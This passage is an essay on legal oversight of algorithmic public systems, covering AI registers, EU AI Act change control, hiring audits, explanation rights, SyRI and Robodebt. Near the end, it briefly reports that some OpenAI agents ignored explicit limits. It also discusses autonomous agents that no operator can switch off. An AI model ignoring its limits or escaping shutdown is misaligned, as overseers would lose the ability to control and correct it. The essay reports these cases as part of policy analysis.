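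Canada launched its register in November 2025 with more than 400 systems from 42 institutions (Government of Canada, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries and found that 86 per cent of the systems were for internal use. The entries described technical functions and expected efficiency in some detail but gave little information on staff discretion, training or how officials handle uncertain results. The paper argues that the register presents AI as reliable equipment rather than as decisions that people can contest.

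Das and colleagues studied the entries, not the systems, so they cannot say how many of the 409 affect people's rights. A tool classed as internal can still affect them. Caseworkers use the benefits agency's fraud score, so a register might well class it as an internal tool. The entry could describe the score accurately but omit that caseworkers clear only one flagged claim in twenty.

The United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template for public bodies to describe their algorithmic tools. The government made it mandatory for central departments in 2024 but had published only 33 records by January 2025, and a parliamentary committee complained about this in March. More records have been published since. The standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with the public directly, and it exempts some sensitive information,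 such as national security material. Because the standard rests on government policy, a claimant generally cannot go to court over a missing record.

The Dutch register, which opened in December 2022, is much larger, with more than 1,000 entries by late 2025. It includes simple rule-based systems and many municipal systems, so its size is a poor guide to how completely it covers learning systems. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that national government bodies had told it about 433 AI systems and only 5 per cent of these were in the register.

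A complete register could still hide implicit expansion if each new entry overwrote the last. The woman who wants to know when moving house began to count against her would learn only that the agency uses a score. To compare year one with year three, she needs dated versions that record the data, the cut-off and the use of the score at each stage.

### Change control in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act ties approval to a system's "intended purpose". Article 3 defines this as the use the developer intends, including the context and conditions given in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, the developer must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Developers of benefits systems carry out this assessment themselves.

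Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the developer did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 25, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the developer's responsibilities. An agency that passes its fraud score to the housing department could therefore take them on too. Much depends on how the supplier's manual describes the system. Using the score on tenants changes the system's purpose if that purpose is described as scoring benefit claims, but the agency can argue that nothing has changed if the stated purpose is "risk assessment in public services".

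Changes to a system that keeps learning do not count as substantial if the developer described them and their effect on performance in the first assessment. Otherwise, every update would require a new assessment, which would make continuous learning impossible. But the developer defines the limits on these changes and can define them loosely.

Suppose the supplier's plan states that the scoring system will retrain every month and stay at least 85 per cent accurate. In a test on 10,000 claims, it makes 1,000 errors, 50 of them among the 500 claimants who have moved three times. A year later, it makes 150 errors among those 500 and the same number as before among everyone else. The error rate for people who move often has tripled to 30 per cent, but overall accuracy has fallen only from 90 to 89 per cent. The system is still within its plan, so nobody has to assess it again. A plan that set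 a maximum error rate for each affected group would have caught the change.

The French rule on self-revising algorithms is stricter where the algorithm decides alone, because the authority must validate the new rules.

None of this yet applies to the fraud score. Lawmakers postponed the duties for listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as lifts and toys to 2 August 2028. The Commission explained that technical standards should be ready before the rules apply, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, six days before the original deadline. The Act as adopted in 2024 also exempted most systems already in service unless their design later changed significantly, but those meant for public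 authorities had to comply by August 2030. An agency that buys a score early and leaves its design alone could therefore avoid change control for years.

### Which changes slip through

The table shows how three of the safeguards would apply to the benefits agency if a German-style statute listed the permitted data and purposes and the AI Act's duties were already in force.

| Change | Statute listing data and purposes | Canada's directive | AI Act |
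|---|---|---|---|
| Housing department reuses the score | Needs an amendment | New assessment | New assessment if outside the stated purpose |
| Score starts to use the population registry | Needs an amendment | Probably a new assessment | New assessment if unplanned and it affects compliance |
| Agency flags 5 per cent of claims, not 2 | Allowed, unless the statute fixes the share | Unclear | Probably none if the supplier made the cut-off adjustable |
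| "Refuse" becomes the default | Allowed | Unclear | Possibly, if it undermines human oversight |
| Caseworkers stop telephoning claimants | Allowed | Probably none | None |
| Supplier retrains the model | Allowed, unless the statute bars it | None if the effect is minor | None if planned in advance |
| Rents rise and more people move | No effect | None | None |

The safeguards work best against reuse, because a new purpose or client group is easy to recognise. The Canadian guide requires a new assessment when a department uses a system for a different service or changes the population it affects, but not for maintenance, security patches or minor retraining.

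These limits work much less well against the three changes that left seven times as many errors uncorrected by year three: the wider cut-off, the preselected refusal and the lost telephone call. None of these clearly triggers a new assessment, and the last does not involve the software at all. Canada's directive requires departments to review their assessments on a schedule as well as after changes. The scheduled reviews might eventually catch such changes, but each department chooses its own schedule.

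An agency could set triggers based on results instead. In year one, caseworkers cleared 480 of 2,000 flagged claims, or 24 per cent. In year three they cleared 250 of 5,000, or 5 per cent. A rule requiring a new assessment whenever this share fell by half would have applied, whatever the cause. The share would sometimes fall for a good reason, such as a more accurate score, but the agency would then have to show this.

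### Expiry dates

A stricter option is to let the authorisation lapse after a fixed period, say three years, unless the legislature or a minister renews it. Supporters of the system then have to act to keep it, instead of opponents having to find a way to stop it. An expiry date also covers gradual changes that no single trigger would catch.

The German judges imposed a deadline of this kind on Hesse, whose parliament passed a revised provision that summer. The French law that allowed experimental camera software for the Paris Olympics set an end date of 31 March 2025. Parliament voted to extend the experiment, but the Constitutional Council struck out the extension because it had too little to do with the bill that contained it. The government had to seek the power again in another bill. In both places, supporters of the power had to defend it again, though the deadline did not stop them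 from asking for more.

If all 409 systems in the Canadian register needed renewal every three years, the government would have to consider about 136 a year and would probably give most of them only a cursory look. Limiting expiry to systems in the two highest impact levels would reduce the work, but it would also give departments another reason to score their systems low.

Expiry can also harm the people it should protect. If the benefits agency has lost the staff who could assess claims unaided, and parliament misses the deadline, 100,000 claimants could wait for their money. The law would therefore need to include a fallback, such as switching off the score while payments continue and having caseworkers check a random sample of claims. A scheduled renewal may also come too late for a fault that appears in the first month, and an agency may put off a useful update until the renewal is approved.

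The agency's own figures for year three would make renewing the score look like an easy decision, but they would not show how many refusals were wrong. Someone independent of the agency would have to reopen a sample of refusals to find out.

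## Checks during and after use: monitoring, audit, reasons and appeal

A reviewer can estimate how often the benefits agency wrongly refuses claims by checking a random sample of files. In year three caseworkers refused 4,750 claims, 2,250 of them wrongly. If the reviewer draws 200 of these refusals at random and finds 94 errors, the true share of wrongful refusals is probably between 40 and 54 per cent. Checking about 4 per cent of the refusal files would therefore reveal a failure that the agency's own statistics hid.

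### What to measure while a system runs

A reviewer can learn little about small groups from a sample of 200 files. If 20 of the files belong to people who moved three times, and 14 of those refusals are wrong, the group's error rate could be anywhere from about 50 to 85 per cent. The reviewer should therefore draw extra files from groups the score may disadvantage. The sample should also include some unflagged claims, so that the reviewer can find out what the score misses.

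Other figures cost less to collect and are available sooner. A jump in the number of claimants who have moved house is visible within weeks, long before anyone knows whether their claims were wrongly refused. Override rates show whether caseworkers still disagree with the score, but not whether they are right. Appeal results need to appear next to the share of people who appealed, because a low number of successful appeals may only mean that few people tried.

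The figures should go to someone who can suspend the system and is not accountable for its savings, and to an outside auditor. New York City relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools (City & State, 2026). The state comptroller examined four agencies and found that each had its own approach to oversight, according to BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight*. The state had no inventory of its systems, which makes it hard for an auditor to know which systems to request error rates for.

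The agency should set the trigger for suspension before it sees the figures, or its managers will argue over each bad result. Suppose it must suspend the score when more than 10 per cent of sampled refusals are wrong. Even if the true rate is 8 per cent, a sample of 200 will exceed that limit by chance roughly one time in eight. A sensible rule would require the agency to check a larger sample first and suspend the score only if the second result confirms the first. During a suspension, the agency should stop refusing people on the basis of the score and keep making payments. Some ineligible people would then receive money for a few more weeks, but the agency can try to recover it, whereas a family that loses its flat after a wrongful refusal may not get it back.

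### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, is a useful test of what compulsory audits achieve. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen applicants or choose staff for promotion must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that a tool is being used. The auditor calculates an "impact ratio", which is each group's success rate divided by that of the most successful group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's ratio is 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule.

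Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool. The city's guidance confirms that employers need not act on the result, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. Other law may still make the employer liable. Since December 2025, the state's human rights law has expressly recognised disparate-impact claims. A published audit could help a rejected applicant bring such a claim, which gives employers a reason to avoid publishing one.

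Employers can avoid the audit requirement without much difficulty. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it exclusively, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. Employers decide for themselves whether their use of a tool meets that description. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) counts only 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

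For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. They cite Wright and colleagues, who use the term "null compliance" for cases where an employer has published nothing and outsiders cannot tell whether it broke the law or was never covered.

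The audits that did appear were often weak. In 83 per cent of them, the auditor lacked data on the race or sex of some applicants. Fifty-three per cent of the audits reported at least one ratio below 0.8, and complete data might have shown more. If all the applicants with missing data belonged to whichever group was being measured, which Gerchick and colleagues accept is unlikely, 70 per cent of the ratios could fall below 0.8. If those applicants resembled the others, the figure would be 28 per cent.

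The law also lets an employer use data pooled from other companies, so the audit may include little or no data on the employer's own hiring. Where real data were scarce, some auditors used invented test data, in at least one case with scores from a random number generator. As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, the rules do not specify how auditors get access to an algorithm, or whether they should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process.

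Enforcement was even weaker. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75 per cent of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department. The law allows penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, but Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote.

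The department has promised to handle complaints better and to ask for demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. It now has a new commissioner, more money and a research division, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts closer scrutiny of algorithmic decisions. Better enforcement would produce more audits, but the law still would not require an employer to fix a tool that an audit showed to be biased.

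### Illinois and the embedded evaluators

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require yearly independent audits of the companies that build the most powerful AI models. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* says the audit requirement applies to developers that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations and earn more than $500 million a year. The requirement takes effect in 2028. California and New York require such companies only to describe how they use outside evaluators, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*.

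The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as employers do in New York City. But the fee must not depend on the result, and the auditor must have no other financial interest in the developer (McDermott, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*). The auditor gets much better access than under the New York law. The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of documents it has published (Wilson Sonsini). It must also keep each unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards (DLA Piper, 2026), so investigators could consult the report after an accident.

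The audit's test is less demanding, because it measures companies against their own safety standards, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) notes. A company that promises little can therefore pass easily, although the law does prescribe which subjects its safety framework must cover. TechNet, an industry coalition, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. The law requires "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Such standards exist for financial accounts, but the auditing profession will largely have to write them for catastrophic risks from AI.

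The public, the attorney general and the state's emergency agency receive a summary and a redacted report. Only the attorney general can seek penalties. The bill that lawmakers passed capped them at $3 million per violation, or 0.6 per cent of the yearly revenue of the smallest company covered.

Two companies have promised something closer to continuous inspection. In September 2026 Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator might notice a problem months before a yearly audit would, while engineers can still change the model. But evaluators who share an office with the engineers may come to share their assumptions, and because the pledges are voluntary, each company decides what the evaluators see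 and how long they stay. The pledges alone are also not evidence that anyone has started work, though published findings would be.

The most important power for such evaluators is probably the freedom to report to outsiders without the company's permission. OpenAI knew about the breach of Australia's Medicare portal for about a month before it told the Australian authorities. An evaluator bound to silence would also have known, but could not have warned them.

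### What an explanation must contain

Audits inform the public about a system, but someone the system has refused wants to know about her own case. The leading European judgment concerns CK, an Austrian woman. A mobile phone company refused her a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her finances too weak. When she asked how the agency had reached that result, it withheld much of the answer, citing trade secrets.

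The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so handing over a complex formula is not enough. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

The benefits agency might tell the woman who moved three times that her score would have stayed below the cut-off if she had moved once. She could then check whether the agency had counted her moves correctly and explain why she moved. But the score may combine dozens of factors, and many other changes might also have kept it below the cut-off. The agency can pick the one that sounds most reasonable. Its explanation also doesn't show that her moves should have counted against her.

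The CJEU ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. This leaves much to the judge, but the company no longer decides alone what counts as a secret. National law may not set a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

That right applies only to automated decisions as the GDPR defines them. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a human takes on the basis of a listed high-risk system's output. If the decision significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The benefits agency could not avoid this duty by showing that a caseworker signed the decision.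 But it could reply that the score was one factor among several, and Article 86 does not clearly require it to say how much weight it gave the score. The right may also have little effect before December 2027, when the duties for listed high-risk systems begin.

### A system that nobody outside could check

Civil-rights groups and a trade union federation had already sued the Dutch state over System Risk Indication, or SyRI, which linked data from several public bodies to find people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. The authorities had used it in poorer neighbourhoods. The state withheld the risk model and its indicators even from the court, partly because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection.

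On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. They did not find that SyRI discriminated, but could not rule it out because nobody outside the government could verify how the model worked. They therefore concluded that the legislation had too few safeguards for such a serious intrusion. The state did not appeal.

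Solicitors Journal's *Algorithmic power and the fragility of accountability* rightly cites SyRI as a system that judges struggled to understand, but the court held that difficulty against the state. Campaigners did not have to prove what was wrong with a model they had never seen. This approach helps claimants because the party that holds the evidence bears the risk of hiding it. It would be harder to apply where a supplier has fully disclosed a learning system and still nobody can explain its results.

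### Why individual appeals miss systematic errors

Suppose a tenth of the 2,250 people whom the benefits agency wrongly refused appeal, and 180 of the 225 win. The agency pays those 180 and changes nothing else. The other 2,070 remain without their money, and many of them don't know there was a mistake. No judge has seen the pattern, because each has seen only one file with one unusual house move.

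In Australia's Robodebt scheme, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled in individual cases from 2017 that averaged income could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish its first-tier decisions, and the department did not appeal. An appeal would have brought the question before a more public forum. Until the test case of 2019, the department could lose a case, cancel that one debt and keep sending letters under the scheme.

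Group litigation prevents an agency from buying off claimants one at a time, and it spreads the cost of experts. In *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and the Law* (2021), Lord Sales suggests that courts look for cases that raise systemic problems and bring them together through pilot cases or group claims. He would also keep the ordinary process fast by letting dissatisfied people ask for a slower, more detailed assessment. That option would help people with unusual circumstances, but each of them would still have to complain.

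Courts and regulators could instead order an agency to reopen every decision that the same fault affected. Michigan did something like this after its unemployment agency used a computer system, MiDAS, to accuse people of fraud between 2013 and 2015. The agency later reviewed more than 22,000 accusations the system had generated without human involvement and found that 93 per cent were wrong, an error rate few people could have guessed from their own letters.

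Reopening decisions is expensive, and public bodies need to be able to close files eventually. But the agency can usually search its own database for everyone it refused after three house moves, if it kept the data, the cut-off and the version of the model. It can start with the people who lost the most. A review should correct mistakes only in the claimant's favour, since otherwise people who were overpaid because of the software would have good reason to fear it. Repayment is not always enough, because a benefit repaid three years late does not restore a tenancy that the claimant has lost.

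### An expert commission

Lord Sales doubts that judges can examine code without help. A claimant would need access to the code, the supplier would demand confidentiality, and each side would call its own experts. He therefore proposes a public commission of programmers, lawyers and ethicists that could inspect commercially sensitive code in confidence, take evidence from interested groups and publish its findings as fully as possible. The commission could examine systems before use and again after a set time. Courts could refer technical questions to the commission, and it could refer human rights questions to the courts.

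Such a commission would have a great advantage over New York City's auditors, because the company under review would not choose or pay it. A claimant could also rely on its report without hiring an expert. The commission would still have to find the systems, which Lord Sales concedes is not straightforward when their makers are scattered across the world. For private systems, he thinks the emphasis may have to be on testing after deployment.

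He also admits that one expert elite would be watching another. Openness reduces that danger, but the commission would probably recruit from the companies it inspects and lose staff to them, as financial regulators do. Its findings would also need to have consequences. A commission that could only publish reports might end up like the New York audits, which produced accurate figures that nobody had a duty to act on. He compares the commission at different points to an information service, a utility regulator and a constitutional court, which would need very different powers.

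### Veitch's argument that law cannot restrain AI

A more radical objection is that no commission or court can oversee these systems. Veitch (2025) argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that autonomous AI is becoming "a-legal", a term he takes from the legal philosopher Hans Lindahl. Unlike an illegal act, which breaks a rule that applies to it, an a-legal act does not fit the distinction between legal and illegal.

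Veitch argues, roughly, that law works by holding persons to rules and threatening them with sanctions, but an autonomous system is not a legal person and the threat of punishment does not motivate it. As such systems begin to act independently of the people who made them, the law can no longer classify their power. Meanwhile, companies profit from them lawfully, and governments come to depend on them too heavily to withdraw them. In Veitch's view, democracies cannot prevent this because they leave economic power largely in private hands, and authoritarian states cannot prevent it because the threat of prison has no effect on software.

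Veitch's claim about sanctions is true, but less follows from it than he thinks. He compares applying law to autonomous AI with reading a criminal statute to a horse, yet the law has regulated horses for centuries by making their keepers liable. Courts and regulators have likewise addressed the people in charge of algorithmic systems. They did so in the judgment that ended SyRI, in holding the German police to the constitution when they used Palantir's software, and in the Dutch authority's fine against Uber.

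Those cases only partly test Veitch's argument, which concerns systems that act beyond their makers' control. He accepts that a developer's own conduct is still either legal or illegal. OpenAI's agents are closer to the systems he describes, since some of them ignored explicit limits. Yet the company still paused their training and held back a release. It did so voluntarily, which is weak evidence that a government could have forced it to, but it shows that someone could stop the systems.

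Veitch's political argument is stronger. Law can license arbitrary power as well as restrain it, and the United Kingdom's 2025 reform allows more automated decisions than before. Robodebt ran for years while lawyers inside government knew of the problem. But Veitch goes too far when he argues that making law protect people from AI would mean abandoning property, individual rights and the other foundations of a capitalist legal order. His example of legalised arbitrary power is the old English rule that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife. English law abolished that rule in the 1990s and kept all of those foundations.

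The hardest case for Veitch's critics is an AI agent that runs on a decentralised network, pays for its own computing and has no operator who can switch it off. Veitch cites research on such agents. A court could still act against the people who launched it, host it or exchange its money. But if they are anonymous or spread over many countries, an order might come long after the harm.
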